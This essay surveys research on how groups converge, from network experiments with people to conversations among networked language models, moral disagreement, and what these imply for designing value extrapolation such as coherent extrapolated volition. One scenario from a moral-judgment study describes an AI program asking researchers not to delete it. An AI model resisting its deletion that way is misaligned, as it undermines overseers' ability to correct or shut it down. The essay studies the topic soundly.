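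These readings may conflict less than they seem to. People's choices can fit Bayes' rule better than they fit any rival rule and still contain many mistakes. The two rules also rarely predict different choices in very small networks. If three people all hear one another, both rules predict that everyone will adopt the majority guess in round 2 and keep it, so data from such a group cannot distinguish them. Small networks do keep the calculations manageable, however. In 2012, Choi, Gale and Kariv analysed their data with a model whose Bayesians make mistakes and expect others to make them too.

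An experiment with four-person networks found clearer signs of persuasion bias, the failure to allow for repetition that DeMarzo and colleagues had described. In *Influential Listeners* (2012), Luca Corazzini and colleagues gave each participant a number and asked the group to estimate the average of all four. Participants could pass on exact figures, so the results did not depend on the coarseness of yes-or-no guesses. According to Chandrasekhar and colleagues, participants' final estimates showed double counting, as the DeGroot model predicts.

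Double counting reduces accuracy only slightly in a group this small. One of the four might exchange figures with the other three, who never heard each other, as Dora did with her ten colleagues. If everyone weighted all figures equally, that person would have 40% of the influence instead of 25%. With independent errors, the error variance of the consensus would be 0.28 times one person's, compared with 0.25 for the simple average.

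Grimm and Mengel (2020) also used yes-or-no guesses in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, but varied how much participants knew about the network. This knowledge changed the share of correct guesses, which is evidence against plain averaging, because someone who only averages the guesses she hears would ignore that knowledge. Participants also gave less weight to neighbours whose information overlapped, though more crudely than a Bayesian would.

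Even so, averaging matched more individual decisions than Bayesian reasoning did, but each rule correctly predicted only about 25–30% of the beliefs on which groups agreed. A rule that describes individuals fairly well can still predict group beliefs badly, because small errors accumulate. If each of seven people follows a rule 87% of the time, as in India and Mexico, and their slips are independent, all seven follow it in a given round only 38% of the time. The slips then affect everyone's next guess.

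People come closer to Bayesian reasoning when they don't have to work out which opinions repeat the same information. Kerem Oktar, Tania Lombrozo and Thomas Griffiths (2024) ran three online experiments in which participants learned the aggregated opinions of others and revised their own. *A Comment on "Learning from Aggregated Opinion"* reports that a Bayesian model predicted the revisions best overall, but a simpler rule fitted a substantial share of participants better. This suggests that people can weigh a single summary of others' views reasonably well, and that their difficulty is working out who has heard what from whom.

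In a laboratory experiment, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz found that neither Bayesian reasoning nor averaging could match the data, even when they allowed for random mistakes or for extra weight on one's own opinion. They describe the two main departures as under-reaction and under-imitation. People in the pooled urn experiments also gave somewhat too much weight to their own evidence. The experiment in India and Mexico classified people only as Bayesians or averagers, so it had to assign people who fit neither type to one of them. The 90% of villagers who weren't Bayesians may therefore include many who weren't averagers either.

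### What large networks do to a group

The structure of a network can be easier to study than the rule each person follows. *Learning in Networks* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared three large networks that had features of real ones. The first had random links. The second had communities with more links inside them than between them. The third, called the Royal Family, had a few highly connected participants and local links among everyone else. As in the smaller experiments, participants received a private signal, guessed, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again.

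Choi and colleagues found that the Royal Family network was more likely to sustain an incorrect consensus, and that the network with communities was more likely to end with lasting diversity of opinion. Both results fit Golub and Jackson's findings on averaging, where celebrities can make a large group less accurate and insular communities slow agreement. With yes-or-no guesses, communities can also contain clans, which prevent agreement.

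So whether social influence harms a crowd's accuracy depends partly on the shape of the network.

### What the coloured balls leave out

These experiments isolate the update rule well because they fix nearly everything else. In India and Mexico, the experimenters chose the bag at random in front of the participants, so everyone had good reason to start at 50%. They also told everyone how reliable a ball was as evidence. Participants therefore had a common prior and a shared understanding of the evidence, which are the two most troublesome assumptions in the theorems on Bayesian agreement. When groups still failed to agree, the cause was the network, the coarse messages or people's reasoning. Outside the laboratory, people might also disagree about what the evidence means.

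The participants couldn't argue, either. Cal could say "blue" but couldn't explain that he had inferred two of the draws from Eve's guess. A few words of explanation would have saved the group several rounds. Markus Mobius, Tuan Phan and Adam Szeidl (2015) partly addressed this in a field experiment that tested averaging against a rule in which people "tag" information with its source, so listeners can avoid counting it twice. Tagging helps with facts, but it is less clear how someone would tag an opinion they formed from many conversations.

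Finally, the questions have right answers, which the experimenters reveal soon afterwards, and nobody cares about yellow or blue for its own sake. A participant has only just formed her first guess, from one ball, so a six-round game is a poor test of whether people stay attached to their opinions for years. Under-reaction in these games may come from the same tendency as anchoring, but it could equally be a sensible response to unreliable neighbours.

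### Language models that agree at the predicted speed

Conversations among language models are much cheaper to run than experiments on people, and a researcher can assign each participant's starting opinion and position in the network. The conversations can also be about contested topics with no known correct answer. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) used groups of 20 agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents exchanged written statements for 80 rounds on one of eight topics, including bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism and remote work.

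Each agent's instructions assigned it a starting position (for, neutral or against) and a weight to give its own previous opinion (80% for "self-confident" agents and 60% for "open-minded" ones), with the rest divided equally among its neighbours. A separate model, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, scored every statement on a seven-point scale, and Yazici and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The full dataset covers 764 conversations and more than 1.2 million statements.

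The agents usually came close to agreement. In the bitcoin conversations, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across the 315 conversations with assigned weights, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083, or half a step on the seven-point scale. It was about twice as high when the instructions omitted the numerical weights.

The speed of agreement matched the theory. If λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the trust matrix with the second-largest absolute value, averaging predicts that disagreement halves every

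ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds, which comes to 3.1 rounds if λ₂ is 0.8 and 6.6 if it is 0.9. Across 110 conversations on networks with different eigenvalues, the measured halving times followed this curve closely.

But the agents' final opinions were typically 0.32 away from the predicted consensus, on a scale of length 1. The predicted consensus was the average of their starting opinions, weighted by influence. When Yazici and colleagues used it only to predict whether an agent would end up for, neutral or against, it was right 32% of the time, no better than chance.

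Where the agents ended up depended mostly on the topic. Yazici and colleagues ran 150 further conversations in which a large majority started on one side. Groups that started against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could change sides. On veganism, groups drifted the other way, towards being in favour. The agents' behaviour was thus closer to reaching the same outcome from any starting opinions than to the DeGroot model, in which the starting opinions determine everything.

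If agents depart slightly from the averaging rule, a theory based on that rule can correctly predict how fast they converge but not the opinion they converge on. Suppose every agent also gives a small weight β to the same opinion b when updating, as truth seekers do with the truth in Hegselmann and Krause's model. Each round then multiplies the slowest disagreement by (1 − β)λ₂ and the group's distance from b by 1 − β. If λ₂ is 0.8 and β is 0.05, disagreement shrinks by 24% a round, compared with 20% under plain averaging. The group agrees within about a dozen rounds and then drifts towards b together. After 80 rounds, less than 2% of its original distance from b remains.

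### Which parts of the models fit

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tested directly for such a pull in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They ran conversations among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control, using three openly downloadable model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma3. For each post, an agent received its assigned starting opinion and a random sample of its neighbours' earlier posts. Another program scored the opinions in the posts between −1 and 1 by comparing them with reference texts for and against.

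Probine and colleagues then fitted eight versions of the averaging model. Some included anchoring to the starting opinion, some gave more weight to neighbours with similar opinions, and some included a pull towards an opinion b that was the same for every agent. To see which parts mattered, they checked how well each version predicted conversations they hadn't used for fitting.

The shared pull mattered most. Adding it cut the error in predicting the group's mean opinion by 81–88% for Llama 3.1, depending on the topic, and by 56–66% for Qwen3. It helped in all nine combinations of model and topic except Gemma3 on climate change. Anchoring barely improved the predictions, and its weight never exceeded 0.04. This is surprising because the instructions repeated each agent's starting opinion before every post. Giving more weight to similar neighbours also made little difference, so the results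 don't support a confidence bound among these agents.

The fitted weights show that starting opinions have little effect. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, an agent's next opinion was a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.67 on its current opinion, 0.29 on the shared opinion of 0.85, 0.04 on its starting opinion and 0.004 on its neighbours' opinions. Under this rule, agents who all started at −1 would end at about 0.63, and agents who all started at 1 would end at about 0.87.

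With weights like these, the agents would end in nearly the same place even if they never heard one another. Versions of the model without social influence did very well, and for several combinations they gave the best predictions. Neighbours mattered more for Qwen3 and usually for Gemma3, but their weight never exceeded 0.18. Most of the final agreement came from running 30 copies of the same model, though observers who saw only that agreement might credit it to the discussion.

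Probine and colleagues avoid calling b the model's real opinion, because the same term could absorb effects of the instructions, habits of wording on a topic, or quirks of the program that scored the posts. They also had only eight test conversations for each combination. Still, the shared pull improved predictions for three families of models and agrees with the drift that Yazici and colleagues saw in a fourth using a different scoring method, so it is probably not purely an artefact of measurement.

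### Opinions that leave the starting range

A shared pull can also take a group beyond the range of its starting opinions, which neither plain averaging nor anchoring to those opinions can do. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) looked for this in a task with right answers. Three copies of the same model received the same list of symptoms, and each gave probabilities for its top five diagnoses from a list of 42 diseases. In each of five further rounds, every copy received its own last answer and one neighbour's, with short explanations, and answered again. Pokharel and Dantu ran ten cases three times each on Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

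In one run with Llama, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above where any of the three copies had started. An agent's probability for the correct disease exceeded the highest starting probability by more than 0.10 in 77% of the Llama runs, 23% of the Qwen runs and 27% of the gpt-oss runs. The difference between the models depends on that cut-off, because with a cut-off of 0.02 the figure was about 75% for all three.

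Bayesians with different evidence can also move outside the range of their starting opinions. That is a weak justification here, because all three copies were given the same symptoms. A copy might learn something from its neighbour's explanation, but the neighbour had no further evidence about the patient. The movement also did not make the diagnoses more reliable. The final answer was right in 43% of the Llama runs and 57% of the runs with each of the other models, although 30 runs per model are too few to establish a real difference in accuracy.

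Pokharel and Dantu explain the movement with a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps pulling an agent toward it and that may differ from the one the agent stated first. To test this, they fitted their hidden-anchor model to two runs of each case and used it to predict the changes in the third. For Llama it explained 44% of the variation, compared with about 5% for plain averaging and for anchoring to the first opinion. For Qwen it did no better than those simpler models on average, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes almost entirely from Llama, and that they inferred the anchors from the agents' answers without finding them inside the language model.

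By contrast, a 2026 study by Yulong He and colleagues, cited by Pokharel and Dantu, found that language models in multi-round dialogues behaved largely as the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts, with a lasting pull towards their first opinions. That study also kept each agent's initial opinion in the dialogue, so reminders alone can't explain why Probine and colleagues found almost no anchoring. The two studies used different topics, models and group sizes, any of which could account for the different results.

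All three of the main studies used groups of identical models, most of them small or fairly old by the time of publication. A group that mixed models from different developers would be a harder test of whether conversation produces agreement. Such a group should settle with lasting differences if each model keeps being drawn toward its own preferred position, but should still agree if the models really average each other's views. Researchers could also run every agent for the same number of rounds without its neighbours' messages, and count only the agreement beyond what these isolated agents reach.

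## Which assumptions hold when the opinions are values

A convergence theorem applies to moral opinions as well as to guesses about an ox's weight, as long as its assumptions hold for both. Different models assume that opinions lie on a scale and can be averaged, that people keep listening to one another, that they agree on what their evidence supports, that they have the same prior, that something draws them towards the truth, or that nobody thinks of anything new while they deliberate.

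### Averaging moral opinions

The trustees can settle on spending 45% of the budget abroad because money can be divided. The midpoint between two moral views is less clear. Suppose Ana thinks it is always wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, and Ben thinks it is right whenever it saves more people than it kills. A rule that allows pushing only to save at least ten people lies between their views, but Ana and Ben may each find it harder to defend than their own view.

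*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which people had to put such views on a scale. In the first, at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 3,288 people rated four actions from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). The actions were consensual sex between siblings, parents smothering a crying baby to hide their family from soldiers, an abortion at 20 weeks, and researchers deleting an AI program that had asked them not to. In groups of three, people then discussed each action for up to two minutes and wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one. Finally, they rated the actions again in private. The second experiment, with 582 people at a TED conference in Vancouver, used two scenarios and had no final private ratings.

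Between 34% and 56% of people gave an extreme rating of 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. Even so, judging by the sample sizes behind the published statistics, groups in Buenos Aires agreed on a rating in about 73% of debates. Neither plain averaging nor averaging weighted by confidence explained the ratings they agreed on, because the person with the middle opinion had more influence than either rule predicts.

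This result is evidence against averaging, but it makes the choice of scale less important. If three people's ratings are 0, 4 and 10, their average is about 4.7. If a researcher had recorded the same views on a scale that squares each rating and divides by 10, the average would correspond to about 6.2 on the original scale. The middle person would be the same on both scales. The closer groups came to adopting the middle rating, the less the rating they agreed on depended on the scale, though they didn't simply adopt the middle one.

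Agreement within groups did not make opinions across the whole crowd more similar. A group's average private rating moved away from the scale's midpoint in 41.1% of debates and towards it in 42.5%. The standard deviation of private ratings rose in three of the four scenarios, including from 3.9 to 4.2 for abortion. If everyone had moved to their group's average, it would have fallen to about 2.3. Some people probably accepted a shared number without adopting it as their own view.

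### Ranking the options along one line

People who can't agree on a number may still come to place the options in the same order along a scale. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) looks for this in nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of moderated discussion and questions to experts, and then interview them again. The polls covered 13 issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy.

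A group's rankings are single-peaked if the options can be put in one left-to-right order where everyone likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. For example, the options for sharing property-tax revenue among towns around New Haven could be ordered as no sharing, voluntary sharing, sharing with state incentives, and sharing required by the state. Someone who likes voluntary sharing best but prefers a requirement to incentives doesn't fit that order. When everyone fits, and people are lined up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite beats or ties with every other option in a majority vote. Without such an order, majorities may prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which leaves the group with no consistent ranking.

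List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering of the options. This share rose by an average of 0.101 during deliberation, with the largest rise on revenue sharing, from 0.515 to 0.803. But the chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice rose on only four of the 13 issues, and fell by 0.046 on average. So participants moved towards a common way of ordering the options without moving towards the same option. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, opinions also come to differ along a single dimension, but only while disagreement shrinks.

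These results may not extend to the most heated moral disputes. The share rose by an average of 0.141 on issues that had received little public attention, but it did not rise on the three that had received the most. On the British monarchy, it stayed at about 0.65, roughly the lowest possible value with three options. Even on these three issues, participants who ended up well informed moved closer to a single order, while the others moved further from one.

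A common order doesn't prove a common understanding. List and colleagues note that people could copy rankings from politicians they support, though the larger gains among well-informed participants suggest that copying doesn't fully explain the result. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) reports simulations in which rational deliberation tends to bring rankings closer to a looser pattern that allows ties for first place. The paper argues that the usual explanation, that people come to agree on what the issue is about, does not apply to this pattern.

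### Whether people keep listening

In Navajas and colleagues' experiments, groups were less likely to agree when their members started further apart. In groups that agreed, people at one extreme gave the first rating of the person at the other extreme about a third of the weight in their final private rating, compared with close to zero in groups that failed to agree. This looks like a confidence bound, but those groups may have agreed because their members were more willing to move.

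Groups were more likely to agree if their middle member was confident and the extreme members were not. They also agreed more often when their ratings were evenly spaced, as in 0, 5 and 10, than when two people started close together, as in 0, 9 and 10. This suggests that agreement came from mediation by the middle member rather than pressure from a majority, although part of the effect may come from people changing their answers when asked twice. Discussion clearly had an effect too. About 45.5% of people with extreme ratings changed them afterwards, compared with 12.8% in a control experiment with 98 students who did not discuss the scenarios.

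All these participants were seated next to someone with a different view and asked to talk. In ordinary life, people can avoid such conversations. Niella and Hodges (2020), in *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, found that pairs who tried to agree on how right or wrong something was succeeded more often than predicted by people who only imagined the conversation. People may therefore avoid conversations that would go better than they fear. But talk among like-minded people can have the opposite effect, and *The Dark Side of Morality* argues that moral beliefs and discourse plausibly contribute to groups dividing into ever more extreme factions.

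### Whether moral peers should move towards each other

Lehrer and Wagner's argument for averaging starts from respect for other people's judgment. In ethics, it isn't obvious who deserves that respect. In 2007, Adam Elga defended the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Someone is your peer on a question if, leaving aside your own reasoning about it, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement.

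This seems to require people to give up most of their controversial moral views. Elga replied that people on opposite sides of such disputes rarely consider each other peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions too, so she has no reason to expect Beth to be as reliable as she is about abortion.

Suppose Ann thinks she is right on 90% of yes-or-no moral questions and that her errors are independent of Beth's. If they agree on 82 of 100 questions, Ann should infer that Beth is also right about 90% of the time. If they then disagree on the next question, Ann's confidence in her answer should fall to 50%. But if they agree on only 50 of the 100, Beth's answers look no better than coin tosses, and Ann should stay 90% confident when they disagree.

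Sarah McGrath drew a more sceptical conclusion in 2008. She argued that a moral belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are, and that many of our beliefs on contested moral questions meet this condition. Someone who shares this view could reply to Elga that people on both sides of the abortion debate agree about murder, theft, promises and much else, so a fair count might come closer to 82 than to 50.

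Katia Vavova argued in 2014 that moving towards the views of people who disagree with you doesn't lead to general moral scepticism. On her account, you should lose confidence only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. If you disagree with someone about almost every moral question, setting aside the disputed questions leaves almost nothing by which to judge their reliability. You then have no independent evidence that they are right or that you are wrong. Disagreement with someone who shares most of your moral views is more troubling.

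If Elga and Vavova are right, people should move most towards those who already largely agree with them. This gives the confidence bound a rationale as well as a psychological explanation. If everyone followed this advice, moral communities could agree internally and have little reason to move towards one another. The weak point is that Ann judges Beth's answers by her own. If her upbringing gave her the wrong answers, the same calculation would lead her to ignore people who could correct her.

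### What a moral intuition is evidence for

Suppose Ana and Ben now each put the probability that pushing the man is wrong at 1/2. They ask three friends separately, and all three feel strongly that it is wrong. Ana thinks each friend had an 80% chance of feeling this way if pushing is wrong and 20% if it isn't. Her odds that it is wrong rise to 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.98.

Ben has a different explanation. He thinks people are as likely as not to have an inborn aversion to this kind of violence, whether or not pushing is wrong. He gives each friend an 80% chance of condemning pushing if people have the aversion and a 20% chance if they don't. He is now about 98% confident that the aversion exists, but his probability that pushing is wrong is still 1/2.

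Ana and Ben give the same probability to every possible series of reactions, so asking more friends will never show which of them is right. As with the newspaper and the honest minister, they agree on the observations but disagree about what the observations mean. A court could have produced independent evidence about the minister, but any test of whether moral intuitions are reliable has to compare them with moral claims, which Ana and Ben would need some other reason to accept.

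Psychology can help identify unreliable moral judgments, but not without moral assumptions. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) list studies in which people's moral judgments depended on the wording of a case, the order of the cases, feelings of disgust and whether someone caused harm up close. Ben could cite the last finding to dismiss his friends' reactions, but it counts against them only if physical closeness makes no moral difference. That is very plausible, as Kauppinen and Hirvelä accept, but it is a moral claim. Arguments from evolution also depend on such claims. If natural selection made people value their survival, whether they are mistaken to value it depends on whether survival is in fact good.

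Rawls proposed filtering out unreliable judgments, including judgments people make when they are upset or stand to gain. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) report critics' objection that some of these filters already assume answers to moral questions. Someone upset by an injustice may see it more clearly than a calm observer. Beisbart and Brun would leave the choice of filters to theories about when intuitions are reliable, but add that people must justify those theories by reflective equilibrium too. Ana and Ben could then each end up with a theory that supports their own reading of the evidence. Beisbart and Brun accept that people can justifiably hold different principles because they interpret the same evidence differently.

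Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how much an intuition about a case should count, even though they know the same cases and arguments. Rawls treated firm convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as provisional fixed points that a theory should match. In 1974, Singer suggested that people's particular moral judgments might all derive from "discarded religious systems" and outdated customs. If so, he thought, philosophers should set them aside and start from axioms as close to self-evident as possible.

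So the assumption least likely to hold is that people agree on what the evidence supports. People who can't agree on a scale can still rank the options, and a good moderator can keep them listening. Different priors matter less as evidence accumulates, provided people read it in the same way. Ana and Ben don't, so more evidence of the same kind won't bring them together. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that even tiny doubts about what evidence means can prevent lasting agreement, and doubts about moral intuitions are often large. People do agree on some standards. Hardly anyone trusts a bribed judge's verdict or a moral theory that contradicts itself. These standards rule out some views, but they don't settle Ana and Ben's dispute.

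### How realists, constructivists and expressivists reply

Realists can say that Ana or Ben is wrong about what the friends' reactions show. Failure to converge doesn't refute realism because, as Kelly and McGrath point out, realism about a subject implies that no method is guaranteed to find the truth about it. Ralph Wedgwood, a realist, argues that a person can have moral concepts only if some of their ethical intuitions are reliable. If he is right, everyone who understands the word "wrong" has some good evidence, but people may still disagree about which of their intuitions are reliable.

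Constructivists hold that what someone would accept from an idealized standpoint determines what is morally true. An intuition matters because of its place in what they would accept. In one version, which Kauppinen and Hirvelä associate with Sharon Street, the standpoint is each person's own values made coherent. Pushing the man could then be wrong for Ana but not for Ben, without either making a mistake. Kantian constructivists try to avoid this result by deriving moral requirements from what any rational agent must accept. If the derivation worked, everyone would have the same standard for judging evidence. But philosophers disagree about whether it works and about what the ideal standpoint should include.

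Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes, such as disapproval or a plan to act in a certain way. On this view, Ana and Ben disagree much as two people who want incompatible things do. Many expressivists still speak of moral truth and evidence, but they treat whether to trust an intuition as partly a moral question. Ana expresses a commitment to being guided by such intuitions, and Ben expresses a different commitment. Agreement on what the evidence supports would then also be agreement in attitude, which deliberation might or might not produce. Averaging is compatible with expressivism in that it doesn't need a true answer, but the expressivist still has to explain why Ana should change her attitude just because Ben's is different.

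### Moral priors and the pull of the truth

Hanson's argument for common priors has some force in ethics. If Ana's parents would have taught her the same things whatever the moral truth was, she has a reason to distrust her moral prior. But she might insist that her tradition was better placed than Ben's to discover the truth, and then they would disagree about that too.

Many philosophers think basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. This also creates a technical difficulty. Kauppinen and Hirvelä note that coherent probabilities must give every necessary truth a probability of 1, so no evidence could raise it. Bayesians can reply that a person can be uncertain about a claim even if it is necessary, which lets Ana be unsure about the bridge. But this reply doesn't help with someone who is certain that a moral principle holds without exception, because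 no evidence will change a probability of 0 or 1.

Evolution is one possible source of a pull towards moral truth. Enoch argues that it has at least pushed people in roughly the right direction, because survival is good and pain is bad. This may explain why people agree that torture is bad. It gives less reason to expect a pull towards the truth on contested questions such as abortion at 20 weeks, where people who all value survival disagree about whose interests count and how much. Extending the argument to those questions would require a reason to think the same evolutionary influences favour the right answers.

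### Thinking of something new

In the averaging models, the question is fixed from the start, and Bayesians can learn only about possibilities they already give some probability. But moral discussion often changes the options. The groups in Buenos Aires had to rate the deletion of the AI program, whereas a real laboratory might agree to keep a copy of the program, which could satisfy both people who had rated deletion at 0 and people who had rated it at 10.

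New distinctions can have the same effect on one person's reflection. In an example from Kauppinen and Hirvelä, Oona believes that hard work deserves a reward, but also that nobody is morally responsible for what they do. She thinks these beliefs conflict until she hears the argument that people can be entitled to what they have without deserving it, which lets her keep most of both. Someone who never heard it might have given up one of them. A new distinction can also divide people who used to agree, so it is hard to predict whether adding ideas will help a group converge.

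Deliberative polls introduce new information but mostly keep the options fixed. In the polls with a usable test, participants' average score on factual questions rose by about 22 percentage points. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes a way to study the effect of new ideas more directly. In a deliberation called Shaping Our Future, a language model labels each statement for the position it takes, how well the speaker justifies it and whether it adds information new to the group. Researchers can then compare these labels with changes in participants' survey answers.

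The table lists the condition each model needs for people to agree (or, for truth attraction, to reach the truth) and how well that condition holds for values.

| Model | What it needs | For facts | For values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated averaging | A meaningful scale and continued listening | Often holds roughly for quantities with units | The scale is doubtful, and listening often stops between moral camps |
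| Anchored averaging | Anchored people who start with the same opinion | Rarely holds, but evidence can discredit an anchor | Rarely holds, and people dispute what would discredit an anchor |
| Bounded confidence | Opinions close enough together, or people in the middle who link them | Varies by topic | Holds in some small groups, but is doubtful between distant camps |
| Bayesians who share evidence | Priors that don't rule out each other's possibilities, and agreement on what the evidence supports | Often holds where people can test their instruments | Holds only for limited shared standards |
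| Bayesians who share conclusions | A common prior and common knowledge of posteriors | Doubtful, though closer among people with similar training | More doubtful, since people disagree about which prior is reasonable |
| Truth attraction | An unbiased pull towards the truth, and contact with anyone who lacks it | Often holds where people can measure or observe | Disputed, with no independent way to check for bias |
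| Individual reflective equilibrium | Similar starting views, aims and choices, with no new ideas | Sometimes holds in narrow technical fields | Unlikely across moral traditions |

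## What the convergence conditions imply for extrapolating values

A convergence theorem assumes a particular process of deliberation. But anyone who wants to act on extrapolated values (the values people would hold after some ideal process of learning and reflection) has to design that process first. If the outcome depends heavily on the design, the designer has partly chosen the values.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

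Yudkowsky starts by distinguishing a decision from a volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity as a whole.

The extrapolation changes people in four ways. They know more, which corrects mistakes like Fred's. They think faster and better. They are more like the people they wish they were, so if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to outgrow it, the AI should not count his wish to kill. Finally, they have "grown up farther together".

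This last condition requires the AI to estimate how people would influence one another, because Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. His reasons are partly realism and partly that he thinks social life helps to make people nicer. The definition of extrapolated values therefore includes a model of who influences whom.

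Besides spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction), Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible.

Coherence depends on how strong people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to cause something specific. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but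 probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

When wishes fail to cohere, the AI's response depends on the cause. If the wishes depend on decisions that humanity has yet to make, it should keep the options open. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, and he rules out forcing an answer.

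But he would let the AI try a few procedures, varying how far it extrapolates and choosing between two orders of evaluation. A human "Last Judge" would then check that the answer made sense. He insists on keeping the search small, and the averaging models support this limit because any figure within the range of a group's starting opinions is the consensus under some set of weights. Someone who tried enough procedures could therefore find agreement on almost anything.

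CEV was meant only as a starting point that could replace itself with whatever system humanity turned out to want. While writing the paper, Yudkowsky also came to doubt that the starting design should include his rules about how much agreement an action needs, since they might make the programmers' first choices too hard to change.

### One changed weight

The three trustees start at 0, 0.4 and 1, and under plain averaging they agree on 0.45. Ben, in the middle, gives half his weight to himself and a quarter each to Ana and Cal. Suppose all the starting opinions stay the same, but Ben moves Cal's quarter to Ana, so that his row of the trust matrix becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0).

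Ana and Ben now both average 0 and 0.4, so they reach 0.2 after one round and stay there. Cal still listens to Ben, and moves from 1 to 0.7, then 0.45, then 0.325, approaching 0.2. The consensus has fallen from 0.45 to 0.2, and Cal's influence weight from 0.25 to zero.

More generally, let w be the weight Ben gives Cal, with 0.5 − w going to Ana. The condition s = sT then gives Ana an influence weight of 0.5 − w, Ben 0.5 and Cal w. The consensus is

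0 × (0.5 − w) + 0.4 × 0.5 + 1 × w = 0.2 + w.

The consensus can therefore fall anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, depending on Ben's attention. The trustees agree completely in every case, and their views are neither unpredictable nor self-contradictory, so all of these results would pass a test for coherence.

CEV could rule out some values of w. If Ben ignored Cal out of a prejudice that Ben himself regretted, an idealized Ben would listen to Cal. But Ben may have no wish that distinguishes a weight of 0.2 from one of 0.3, even though the difference moves the consensus by 0.1.

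### Other choices in designing an extrapolation

Deciding who takes part raises the same problem. Suppose a designer leaves Cal out. If the quarter of Ben's weight that went to Cal goes to Ana instead, she and Ben agree on 0.2. If Ben keeps it, they agree on about 0.27. Under bounded confidence, membership can also determine whether the group reaches consensus, since removing someone from the middle of the range of opinion or adding someone at the end can leave the group permanently divided.

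Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees later. He admits that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still prefers a collective process to extrapolating each person separately, because a collective process could choose to give power to individuals, but separate individuals could not redesign the rules for how they interact.

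The order of private reflection and conversation can matter as much as who is in the group. Suppose reflecting alone moves any trustee whose opinion is below 0.42 to 0.1, and any trustee above it to 0.9. If the trustees talk first, with their original weights, they agree on 0.45, and reflection then moves all three to 0.9. If they reflect first, Ana and Ben move to 0.1 and Cal moves to 0.9. They then talk and agree on 0.3, and further reflection moves them all to 0.1.

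Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule with a confidence bound of 0.6, whether the trustees agree would depend on whether they talk or reflect first. Talking first would bring them to about 0.456. If they reflected first, Cal would end up 0.8 away from the others, too far for either side to influence the other.

Talking first is not necessarily safer, because if people hear only one another's conclusions, an information cascade can start before most of them have contributed anything. Reflecting alone and then exchanging reasons would guard against this, but people could settle into different equilibria while they are apart.

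A designer must also decide how strongly people's starting values bind them. If all three trustees are equally open, the final gap between Ana and Cal falls below 0.1 only if their openness is above about 0.95. Strong anchoring therefore preserves disagreement. When anchoring is weak, the trustees nearly agree, but what they agree on depends mostly on the trust matrix. A designer who set openness just high enough for the trustees to count as agreeing would be assuming the agreement that the extrapolation was supposed to test for.

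Stopping deliberation at the first sign of agreement can give an arbitrary consensus that further discussion would have overturned. When only Ana was slightly anchored, for example, the trustees gathered near 0.45 before drifting towards 0. Even a long period of stability doesn't guarantee that agreement will last, because Bayesians can agree for a long time and then diverge.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) argues against stopping deliberation immediately, because an agent who maximizes its current values does worse than one who refines them first. But that argument assumes that reflection takes almost no time or effort. When it takes more, the paper suggests treating the right amount of reflection as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent weighs the expected benefit of continuing against the time and effort required. For values, that calculation needs a standard for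 judging the benefit, and people's standards may change as they reflect.

### Whether people could choose their own procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that using whatever procedure people would themselves choose on reflection still leaves choices that no fact settles. Suppose a certain novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing, but after reading the novel she might call it insight. Her extrapolated values depend on whether ideal reflection includes reading it.

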